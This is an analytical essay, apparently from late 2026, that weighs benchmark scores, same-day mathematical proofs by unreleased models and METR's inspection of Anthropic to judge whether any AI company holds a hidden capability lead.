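| Sudden jump by one company | Rivals need months to match it | Rivals match it within weeks | The leader matches rivals quickly, but they can't match the leader |

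### The race in 2026

GPT-4 scored 122 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2023, and the record has since risen to 174. Globaia, a group that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 occasions on which it passed from one company to another, or about one every four months. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had taken first place for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Scores for the autumn come from Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and from Epoch's November updates:

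| Date | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro, 160 | Fable 5, 161 | 1 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | Fable 5.1, 164 | 2 |
| Late October | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | Opus 5.5, 169 | 0 |
| 9 November | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | Fable 5.2, 174 | 5 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, about 174 | Fable 5.2, 174 | About 0 |

Release timing alone can produce a lead of one or two points. Suppose two equally advanced companies each improve by 14 points a year and alternate releases, with one new model coming out each month. The newer model is always ahead by one month's progress, about 1.2 points, so first place changes hands every month.

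Fable 5.2's five-point lead is harder to explain this way. At the usual pace, gaining five points takes more than four months, yet OpenAI closed the gap in eight days. It couldn't have trained and tested GPT-6.2 Astra in that time, so it must have had the model, or something close to it, when Fable 5.2 came out. Quick responses like this would be likely if companies commonly withheld models.

But when companies release models often, some releases will fall in the same week by chance. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average. If OpenAI kept to that interval and ignored its rival, it would release something in the eight days after a given date about 16% of the time. If the chance under common withholding is, say, 50%, the likelihood ratio is only about 3. And if OpenAI is the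 company with the hidden lead, outsiders should expect it to answer Anthropic just as quickly.

Google's recent jump was less dramatic than it looks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, nine points more than Gemini 3.8 Flash scored in early September, but Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper ones. The last large model before Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6 in February, according to Epoch AI. The gain between the two large models works out to about 14 points a year, which is the usual pace. A company that rarely releases large models will seem to leap forward each time it releases one.

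### How much a five-point gap means

ECI scores are uncertain partly because they depend on estimates of how hard the benchmarks are. Fable 5's 90% interval is 6.4 points wide. If the intervals for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are equally wide and their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the difference between their scores is √2 times as wide, or about 9 points. Either company could then have a lead of 4.5 points, or nearly four months, even if their scores were roughly tied.

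The errors probably aren't independent, though. Epoch AI measures every model relative to the two older ones that fix the scale. If it has misjudged how hard the newest benchmarks are, the scores of all the leading models will be off in the same direction, and the gaps between them will be less affected. This seems to have happened in the autumn. Between Lee's analysis and late October, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166. The revision to Astra's score equalled two and a half months of progress, but the gap between the two models changed by only one point.

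Saturation makes small differences harder to see. Epoch AI notes that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and some now much faster. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75%, Fable 5 88%, and GPT-6 Astra, by OpenAI's figures, 98%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a gain of 3.5 ECI points lifts a score of 50% to 67%, but a score of 98% only to 99%. A leader could therefore release its best model and still score about the same as its rivals on a nearly saturated test.

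Safeguards can lower a score too. When Fable 5 refuses a task, a tester has to decide whether to count a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, saw Fable 5 hand about 8% of tasks to the older model. Suppose Fable 5 would have got 80% of those tasks right and Opus 4.8 gets 60%. Letting Opus 4.8 answer would lower the overall score by 1.6 percentage points, and counting the refusals as failures would lower it by 6.4. A company with strict safeguards may therefore look further behind than it is. Independent testers couldn't score Mythos 5 because Anthropic didn't release it to the public.

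A single number also averages over skills that matter unequally here, because skill at building AI counts far more than average skill toward a lead that compounds. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. The same pattern appeared in the next pair of models: in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and AI research, but called it bad at software engineering.

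### The Mythos jump

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, suggests that the scale could reveal a sudden acceleration, such as one that automated AI research might cause. Progress on the scale sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, which Epoch AI links to the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of those models but didn't gain a lasting advantage, because its rivals soon had their own.

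Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, looked like another break. On Anthropic's graph of its own index, Claude Opus 4.6 stands at about 153 in February and Mythos Preview at about 161 two months later. Those eight points would have taken about six months at the old rate. Anthropic estimated the change of pace by fitting one straight line before a chosen model and another after it:

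| Model where the second line starts | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 times |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 times |

Moving the break by one model more than doubles the estimated speedup, so neither figure deserves much trust.

A larger training run could have produced a one-time jump, after which progress would return to its old pace. Leaked information placed Mythos in a new tier of models larger than Opus, and one outside guess put its training compute at about 10²⁷ operations. But that is roughly what long-run growth in training compute would predict for 2026, so it wouldn't explain a break in the trend. The guess may also be too high, since Kaplan has written that public estimates of Claude's training compute usually are. Anthropic credited human research. It said it had interviewed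 the people responsible and found that AI hadn't helped them significantly, but it kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check.

At first the evidence favoured a one-off step, because Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was back on the old trend line. Later models make a lasting change look more likely. If Anthropic's progress had returned to its old pace after Mythos, its best released model should have scored about 170 on the company's index by November. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, a rate of 31 points a year since April, assuming Anthropic hasn't rescaled the index. Epoch's index also suggests a lasting change. The public record rose from 161 in mid-June to 174 on 9 November, or 32 points a year. Even if upward revisions account for three of those points, the rate is still about 25. These figures are consistent with METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress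 has roughly doubled in speed.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI looks small even in cybersecurity, the field Mythos Preview was best known for. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days after the Mythos announcement, scored 162. Mantell and Stewart warn, however, that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. OpenAI's best general score has also risen quickly, from GPT-5.5 Pro's 160 in April to about 174 in November, or about 25 points a year before allowing for revisions. When two rivals speed up together, a shared cause is more likely than a secret advantage at one of them.

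### Open-weight models as a check

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Most of the best ones come from Chinese companies that have less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. The time open models take to match the leading closed models roughly measures how fast capabilities spread.

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from three to ten months. Several come from Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* gave another on 3 December 2026, when the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A forum analysis from the spring compared eight private benchmarks, whose questions are supposed to be secret, with nine public ones.

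| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| Forum analysis, spring 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Forum analysis, spring 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
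| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis's scores | 3 months |

The estimates count back to the date when a closed model first did as well as today's best open one. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to beat that score. But GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 7.8 points higher, and at 14 points a year Kimi's makers would need more than six months to reach it. Epoch's average for early 2026 has the same mismatch, with a lag of four months but a gap of eight points.

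The difference between results on private and public benchmarks is a reason for caution about every comparison of this kind. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train more on tasks that resemble the public tests, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. Open models may also do worse on private tests because testers often run them through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can reduce a model's performance. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, which may have inflated closed models' scores on a supposedly private test. Still, if tuning can hide four months of difference between open and closed models, it could also hide some of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

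Researchers also disagree about whether open models are catching up. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each period. The lag fell from 8.5 months for the first reasoning model to 4.8 months for Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the AI agent period. The forum analysis, which averages over many score thresholds, found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

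The methods behind a released model don't stay exclusive for long, but this is weaker evidence against a hidden lead than it seems. Developers of open models can't distill a model that its maker keeps to itself, and they may release their own models sooner after training than closed developers do. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February, Anthropic took 114 days to release Fable 5. If a Chinese developer waits only one month, a four-month lag between releases means a lag of nearly seven months between finished models.

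If closed companies withheld more of their best models, the public frontier would slow and open models would catch up with it, even while the best internal models pulled further ahead. A sudden fall in the open-weight lag could therefore reflect either withholding or faster progress by open models. Epoch's general estimates of the lag have risen from three months to four, so they show no such fall so far. Raschka's figure comes from a different set of tests.

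### When equal scores meet real work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons why benchmark scores can diverge from usefulness at work. Benchmark designers often want to distinguish new models from old ones rather than models from human workers, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train models for the tests. Cloutier and colleagues saw this divergence when an open model, Kimi K3, beat Fable 5 on the tests they had picked, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

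Epoch tried to get around these problems by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning studies. Each model had a workspace and a Google account, and made one attempt without human help. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In November, their successors tied at the top of the ECI, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's new model had gained about five points on the index but none on the work tasks.

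Luck could account for part of the 17-point gap. If a model's scores vary by about 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of nearly 11. Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the error somewhat, so the gap is suggestive, but it could easily shrink in a repeat test. The result matters because the weaknesses in the October round included designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. An AI company needs those skills to speed up its own research, and most benchmarks barely test them.

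### What parity can rule out

The public ranking has probably had the top companies in the wrong order at least twice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took first place in June 2024 with a score of 130, but according to Redwood Research's figures, OpenAI had already been working privately with o1 for about seven months. That September the smallest version, o1-mini, scored 136.6, according to Epoch AI. The roles were reversed at the end of April 2026, when OpenAI's best public model was three points ahead of Anthropic's, but Anthropic had Mythos Preview. If Anthropic hadn't announced it, outsiders would have seen a smooth trend with OpenAI in front. In both cases, though, the public leader could have been holding something back too.

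Parity sets a minimum for how good each company's best model is. OpenAI's best model is at least as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, so Anthropic's lead can't be larger than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's best model. That gap was 9.9 points on Anthropic's index in November. At Anthropic's rate since April of 31 points a year, that is about four months of progress, or less than three at the faster rate of its internal models that autumn. This rules out a year's lead over OpenAI, unless Anthropic has a better model than the internal one it described.

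Public scores can put an upper limit on a company's possible lead only if we know how good its best internal model is. OpenAI and Google haven't published a general capability score for their best internal models, so equal public scores put no limit on how far ahead either company might be.

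## Near-simultaneous results from unreleased models

In the autumn of 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Each solution puts a lower bound on the ability of the model that found it, even if the company never releases that model. When two companies solve the same problem, the dates of their solutions are also evidence about the gap between them.

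A company can't fake a proof, because other people can check it. Many of the new proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one the company announced, but a person can read the file's statement of the theorem and compare. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that in October one of OpenAI's Lean files proved a slightly weaker theorem than the one in the paper, though it was still enough to settle the question.

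The story behind a proof is much easier to fake than the proof itself. Publication shows that the company had the proof by that day, but outsiders usually have only the company's word for when it was found, how many attempts it took and how much humans helped. OpenAI announced in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) raised troubling questions about how it had done so.

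### The same problem on the same day

The closest match between two companies concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to find whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. According to the hypothesis, no method can do much better. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume this or something stronger.

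Novaknown reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both found a faster method on 16 October. The companies announced their results on the same Monday, 26 October, as AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) also records. Their papers even give the same running time:

steps needed = 2^O(n × log log n ÷ √log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

Four weeks later, on 23 November, both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers by formulas that differ only in plus and minus signs. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly, but Valiant conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, puts Anthropic's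 release at 05:43 Beijing time on 24 November and OpenAI's at 09:30, 3 hours and 47 minutes later.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares the two theorems in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). For a table with n rows, and with c standing for some constant, the minimum number of steps is:

Anthropic: n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

OpenAI: n^(c × (log n)^(1/4))

Both eventually exceed any fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Anthropic's minimum grows slightly faster, so its theorem is a little stronger.

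OpenAI probably didn't copy its proof from Anthropic's in those four hours. A copy would probably have the stronger bound, and OpenAI's Lean version is 440,000 lines long, compared with 73,000 for Anthropic's. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. More likely, OpenAI already had all or most of a proof, and Anthropic's release prompted it to publish. In that case, the four hours show how quickly OpenAI could post a paper, and the two discoveries could be months apart, in either order.

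### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, the two companies announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both were testing unreleased models. They did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The shared announcement date is no evidence that the companies are equally advanced, because they consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months", so one could have been several months ahead of the other. They also don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. Anthropic had been working on such problems since at least July, when it published *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had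 found on a new signature scheme called HAWK and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

Outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack because, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, a company can release the code for a complete attack and let anyone confirm that it recovers secret keys. Outsiders can't check the December findings this way, but there is still good reason to believe them. Three US agencies issued their own warning on 2 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency has also confirmed that the discovery is valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This is strong evidence that both companies' internal models are very capable, but it gives almost no indication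 of which company is ahead.

### Results from one company

Other results each came from only one company. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) lists OpenAI's results from September and October. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) and Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) cover the two results from December.

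| Result | What it concerns | Company and date |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem solved | Whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions | OpenAI, 8 September |
| 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | Many fields, including a looser "quasi" version of the Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI, early October |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | How the prime numbers are distributed | Anthropic, 20 November |
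| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture proved | The statistics of class groups, which measure how far unique factorisation fails in a number system | Google DeepMind, 2 December |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved | Whether every space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly | OpenAI, 4 December |

A year's lead over the other company should have let OpenAI prove the Riemann hypothesis long before 20 November, or let Anthropic solve Navier–Stokes long before September. Either company could have kept such a result quiet, but it would have given its rival the credit for one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The mixture of winners fits close rivals with different strengths better than a single hidden lead.

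However, a result from only one lab is weak evidence of a lead, because a rival has little reason to publish a second proof later. If OpenAI had needed another two weeks to prove VP ≠ VNP, it might have dropped the problem, and outsiders would have seen only Anthropic's proof.

Published results also help rivals. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians used OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to shorten one of OpenAI's October proofs, about a possible irregularity in the primes called a Landau–Siegel zero. One version is three pages long. Anthropic had about six weeks to study OpenAI's work on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis before it released its own proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. It isn't clear from the dates whether OpenAI's work helped.

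### What the dates imply about a lead

Suppose Anthropic's best model is always L months ahead of OpenAI's, and both companies try the same problems with every new model. Anthropic should then solve each problem about L months earlier. Luck blurs this, because one model may hit on the key idea at its first attempt and another at its fiftieth. If the difference between the two dates follows a bell curve around L, with a standard deviation of s months, a tie is more likely between level companies than with a lead of L months by a factor of:

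likelihood ratio = e^(L² ÷ 2s²)

| Lead | Ratio if s is 3 months | Ratio if s is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | About 3,000 | 7.4 |

The same figures apply to a lead by OpenAI. One tie is therefore good evidence against a one-year lead but very little against a three-month lead. The formula requires discovery dates, which are available for only one of the three shared results, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

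Even if the companies were exactly level and s were only one month, their models would make the discovery on the same day only about once in 75 cases, so a shared trigger is more likely, such as a rumour that a rival was making progress. The tie would still show that both companies had a good enough model by mid-October. But a rumour could also have been a valuable hint. Researchers had built on the hypothesis for years, so a company that heard that its rival had refuted the hypothesis would have known to look for a faster method instead of a proof that none exists. A similar rumour about VP ≠ VNP would have helped less, since Valiant's conjecture was already the expected answer.

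Publication dates are less useful because companies choose them. Novaknown, citing the journal *Science*, reports that OpenAI spent ten days rewriting its paper on the hypothesis after a "completely unreadable" first version. OpenAI says in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it took outside experts' advice on how to release that result and two others.

A company with a hidden lead could also create a tie by holding a finished proof until a rival published. OpenAI released its proof of VP ≠ VNP second, so it could have done this. But its bound was weaker than Anthropic's, and if it had been a year ahead, it would have had plenty of time to improve it. If Anthropic had the hidden lead, it must have held back its proof for months and then released it just when OpenAI had one too, which would be quite a coincidence unless Anthropic had heard that OpenAI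 was close.

Different start dates could also hide a lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead but began working on these problems six months after OpenAI, every discovery would look like a tie. Those ties would share one cause, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. A long delay seems less likely now that an attempt can take little compute. Anthropic says its model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input and 14 million tokens of output, roughly as much text as 100 novels. That figure may leave out failed runs.

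A company can also make up for a weaker model by spending more on repeated attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A's model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and company B's in 1%. With 10 attempts, A has a 65% chance of at least one solution. With 100 attempts, B has a 63% chance. Outsiders see only the proofs, so the companies would look about equal to them, although A's model is ten times as likely to succeed on any one attempt.

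In July, an MIT student and two University of California cryptographers separately proved the same result, using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways (Hall, *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*). OpenAI and Anthropic use different models, but those models were trained on much of the same mathematical literature, so both may become able to solve certain problems at about the same time. Outsiders should expect this if neither company is far ahead.

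*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources for the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Together with the shared discoveries, this is better evidence that several labs are withholding stronger models than that one lab has a hidden lead. But "far more powerful" is vague, and public models can do impressive mathematics too. On 23 November, the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, three researchers posted a faster way to find the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point in a network. This had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released six days earlier.

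Finally, companies that are equally good at mathematics may differ in AI research. A mathematical problem has a fixed goal, and a computer can check the answer. AI research also takes the kind of judgement that Epoch AI's work tasks required, and Fable 5.2 did much better on those than GPT-6.2 Astra. If the companies' internal models differ in a similar way, one company could improve its AI faster without being any quicker to prove theorems.

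### What a record of attempts would add

Outsiders see successes but rarely learn how many attempts were made. The October manuscripts are a partial exception. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The company reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9%. If Anthropic had given its best model of that month the same problems and computing budget, comparing the two rates would have been much better than comparing a few famous proofs. A fair test is harder now because newer models may have been trained on OpenAI's answers.

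Knowing when a lab tried and failed would help to date a capability. An August headline on the website that carries 张's article reports that Anthropic had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Anthropic succeeded about three months later. If OpenAI made a serious attempt in November with a similar budget and failed, that would be evidence that Anthropic was ahead in this kind of mathematics, but OpenAI's lack of a proof means very little if it never tried.

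A useful record would give the model, the date, the number of attempts, the computing used and any human help. Companies could make the dates of successes credible without revealing the proofs. On the day a model finds a proof, its maker could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file containing the proof. When the company later released the file, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the proof existed by that date.

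Failures are harder to verify than successes. A company that wanted to hide a lead could leave successes out of the record, use a weaker model or stop its best one early. Outsiders couldn't tell a staged failure from a real one unless an inspector could see the original logs and run the model.

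## What company disclosures and outside inspections show

METR has come closest to being that inspector. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later.

METR's team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR did not run the unreleased models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it worked from records and interviews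 and never asked to try them.

### About twice as fast

Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Its main public evidence is the growth of scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, since October 2025:

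| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At the bottom of that range, Anthropic has barely sped up.

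The 1.4 figure is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the 1.4 the misleading figure. Either way, a company that starts behind can grow faster than the frontier for a while by catching up. Anthropic regained first place on Epoch's public index only in June 2026, so some of its acceleration may have been catch-up.

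METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One way to get that figure is to divide the speed-up multiplicatively:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 from AI, and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 from everything else

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on the share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

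METR lists several ways its conclusion could be wrong. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR doesn't know how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to messier work. In the other direction, AI may be closer to automating research than the benchmarks suggest.

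The finding surprised people who follow the field closely, including some at METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Public signs had evidently not made the acceleration obvious.

### What the released models leave out

The released models alone give weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that an outsider who saw only those models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in April and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. That explanation no longer fits when the unreleased models are included. An earlier estimate of the acceleration, in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7 times. Adding the more recent internal models raised it to about 1.9 times.

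A jump and a lasting acceleration look alike at first. Suppose models have been improving by 15 points a year. In one case, a model jumps 6 points and then the old rate resumes. In the other, there is no jump, but the rate rises to 28.5 points a year, 1.9 times the old one. The two lines cross after about five months and take another four to move 4.5 points apart, a gap still within the measurement error for some models. Someone who can see models two months before release can tell the two cases apart two months sooner.

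Withholding also flattens the public curve:

public growth = internal growth − growth of the internal-public gap

If internal models gain 28.5 points in a year and the gap widens by 3 points, released models gain 25.5 points, and the speed-up appears to be 1.7 times instead of 1.9. To hide the acceleration completely, the company would have to widen the gap by 13.5 points that year, or nearly six months of progress at the new speed. Anthropic's whole gap in November was about half that size. Ordinary delays can therefore make an acceleration look smaller, but a company would have to hold back much more progress to hide a doubling.

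For models that were never released, the assessment uses the date when most Anthropic employees first had access. An analyst who combines these internal dates with the release dates of other models will exaggerate the acceleration. If release comes two months after internal access, the newest models would appear nearly 5 points too high for their dates, enough to turn a speed-up of 1.6 over one year into 1.9.

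METR's baseline already includes the speed-up of spring 2024, which came with reasoning models and shows up strongly on three of the four public measures that Epoch AI checked. Anthropic's doubling comes on top of that speed-up. Public evidence may also become less useful. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure in public models.

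None of this shows a lead, because the same gap may be widening at Anthropic's rivals.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to keep rivals from using its secrets to speed up their own work. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR's table of missing items includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

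The hidden evidence about bottlenecks is a serious loss for outsiders, because whether a lead compounds depends on whether experiments, compute or human judgement will soon hold research back. Readers have to rely on METR's account of this. Seeing the evidence wouldn't settle everything, however. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

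Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. He defended the redactions on the same grounds. But every company has some trick its rivals lack, so the redactions are very weak evidence of a lead.

Outsiders' reliance on METR's judgement should depend partly on its independence. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the evaluation Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. These facts justify some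 caution, but METR still published a less reassuring conclusion than the one in Anthropic's own public report, which an evaluator eager to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to do.

### Why activity isn't progress

The best-known figure published by a company comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. It reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, such as writing and running code. OpenAI counts how long its agents run and divides the total into eight-hour days. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, the figure means 24.8 hours of agent runtime for each eight-hour human day, with many agents running at once.

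Total agent runtime was still below total human labour before June, so runtime had at least tripled in under three months. But runtime includes failed attempts, and an agent that takes six hours on a task counts for twice as much as one that takes three. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

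OpenAI also reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. They posted fewer requests for technical help, apparently because agents now answer them. OpenAI says its systems have reached the level of a research intern, meaning they can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It cautions that its available compute has grown, which would allow more experiments anyway, and that it doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to rise as fast as these metrics.

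Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports about eight times as much code per engineer, though the company says this overstates the true productivity gain. In informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, the average response was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

| Measure | Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Time spent running, including on failures |
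| Code | Anthropic | 8 times as much per engineer | Volume of code, whatever it is worth |
| Staff polls | Anthropic | 12 times faster | How fast people feel |
| AECI growth | Anthropic | 1.9 times faster | Gains in benchmark scores |

The last two figures can both be right. If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the total:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the time that AI can speed up, and k is how much faster that part becomes. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the time needed to improve a model goes on staff work and half on waiting for training runs and experiments. If staff work becomes 12 times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even if staff work took no time, the whole process would be only twice as fast.

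Anthropic has also published an estimate of how much of its research AI does or leads. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) calls the change in this estimate over 12 months a paradigm shift. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from the data that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. The estimate comes closer to measuring the ability that would make a lead compound, but it still measures who does the work. The tasks still left to humans may take the longest to automate.

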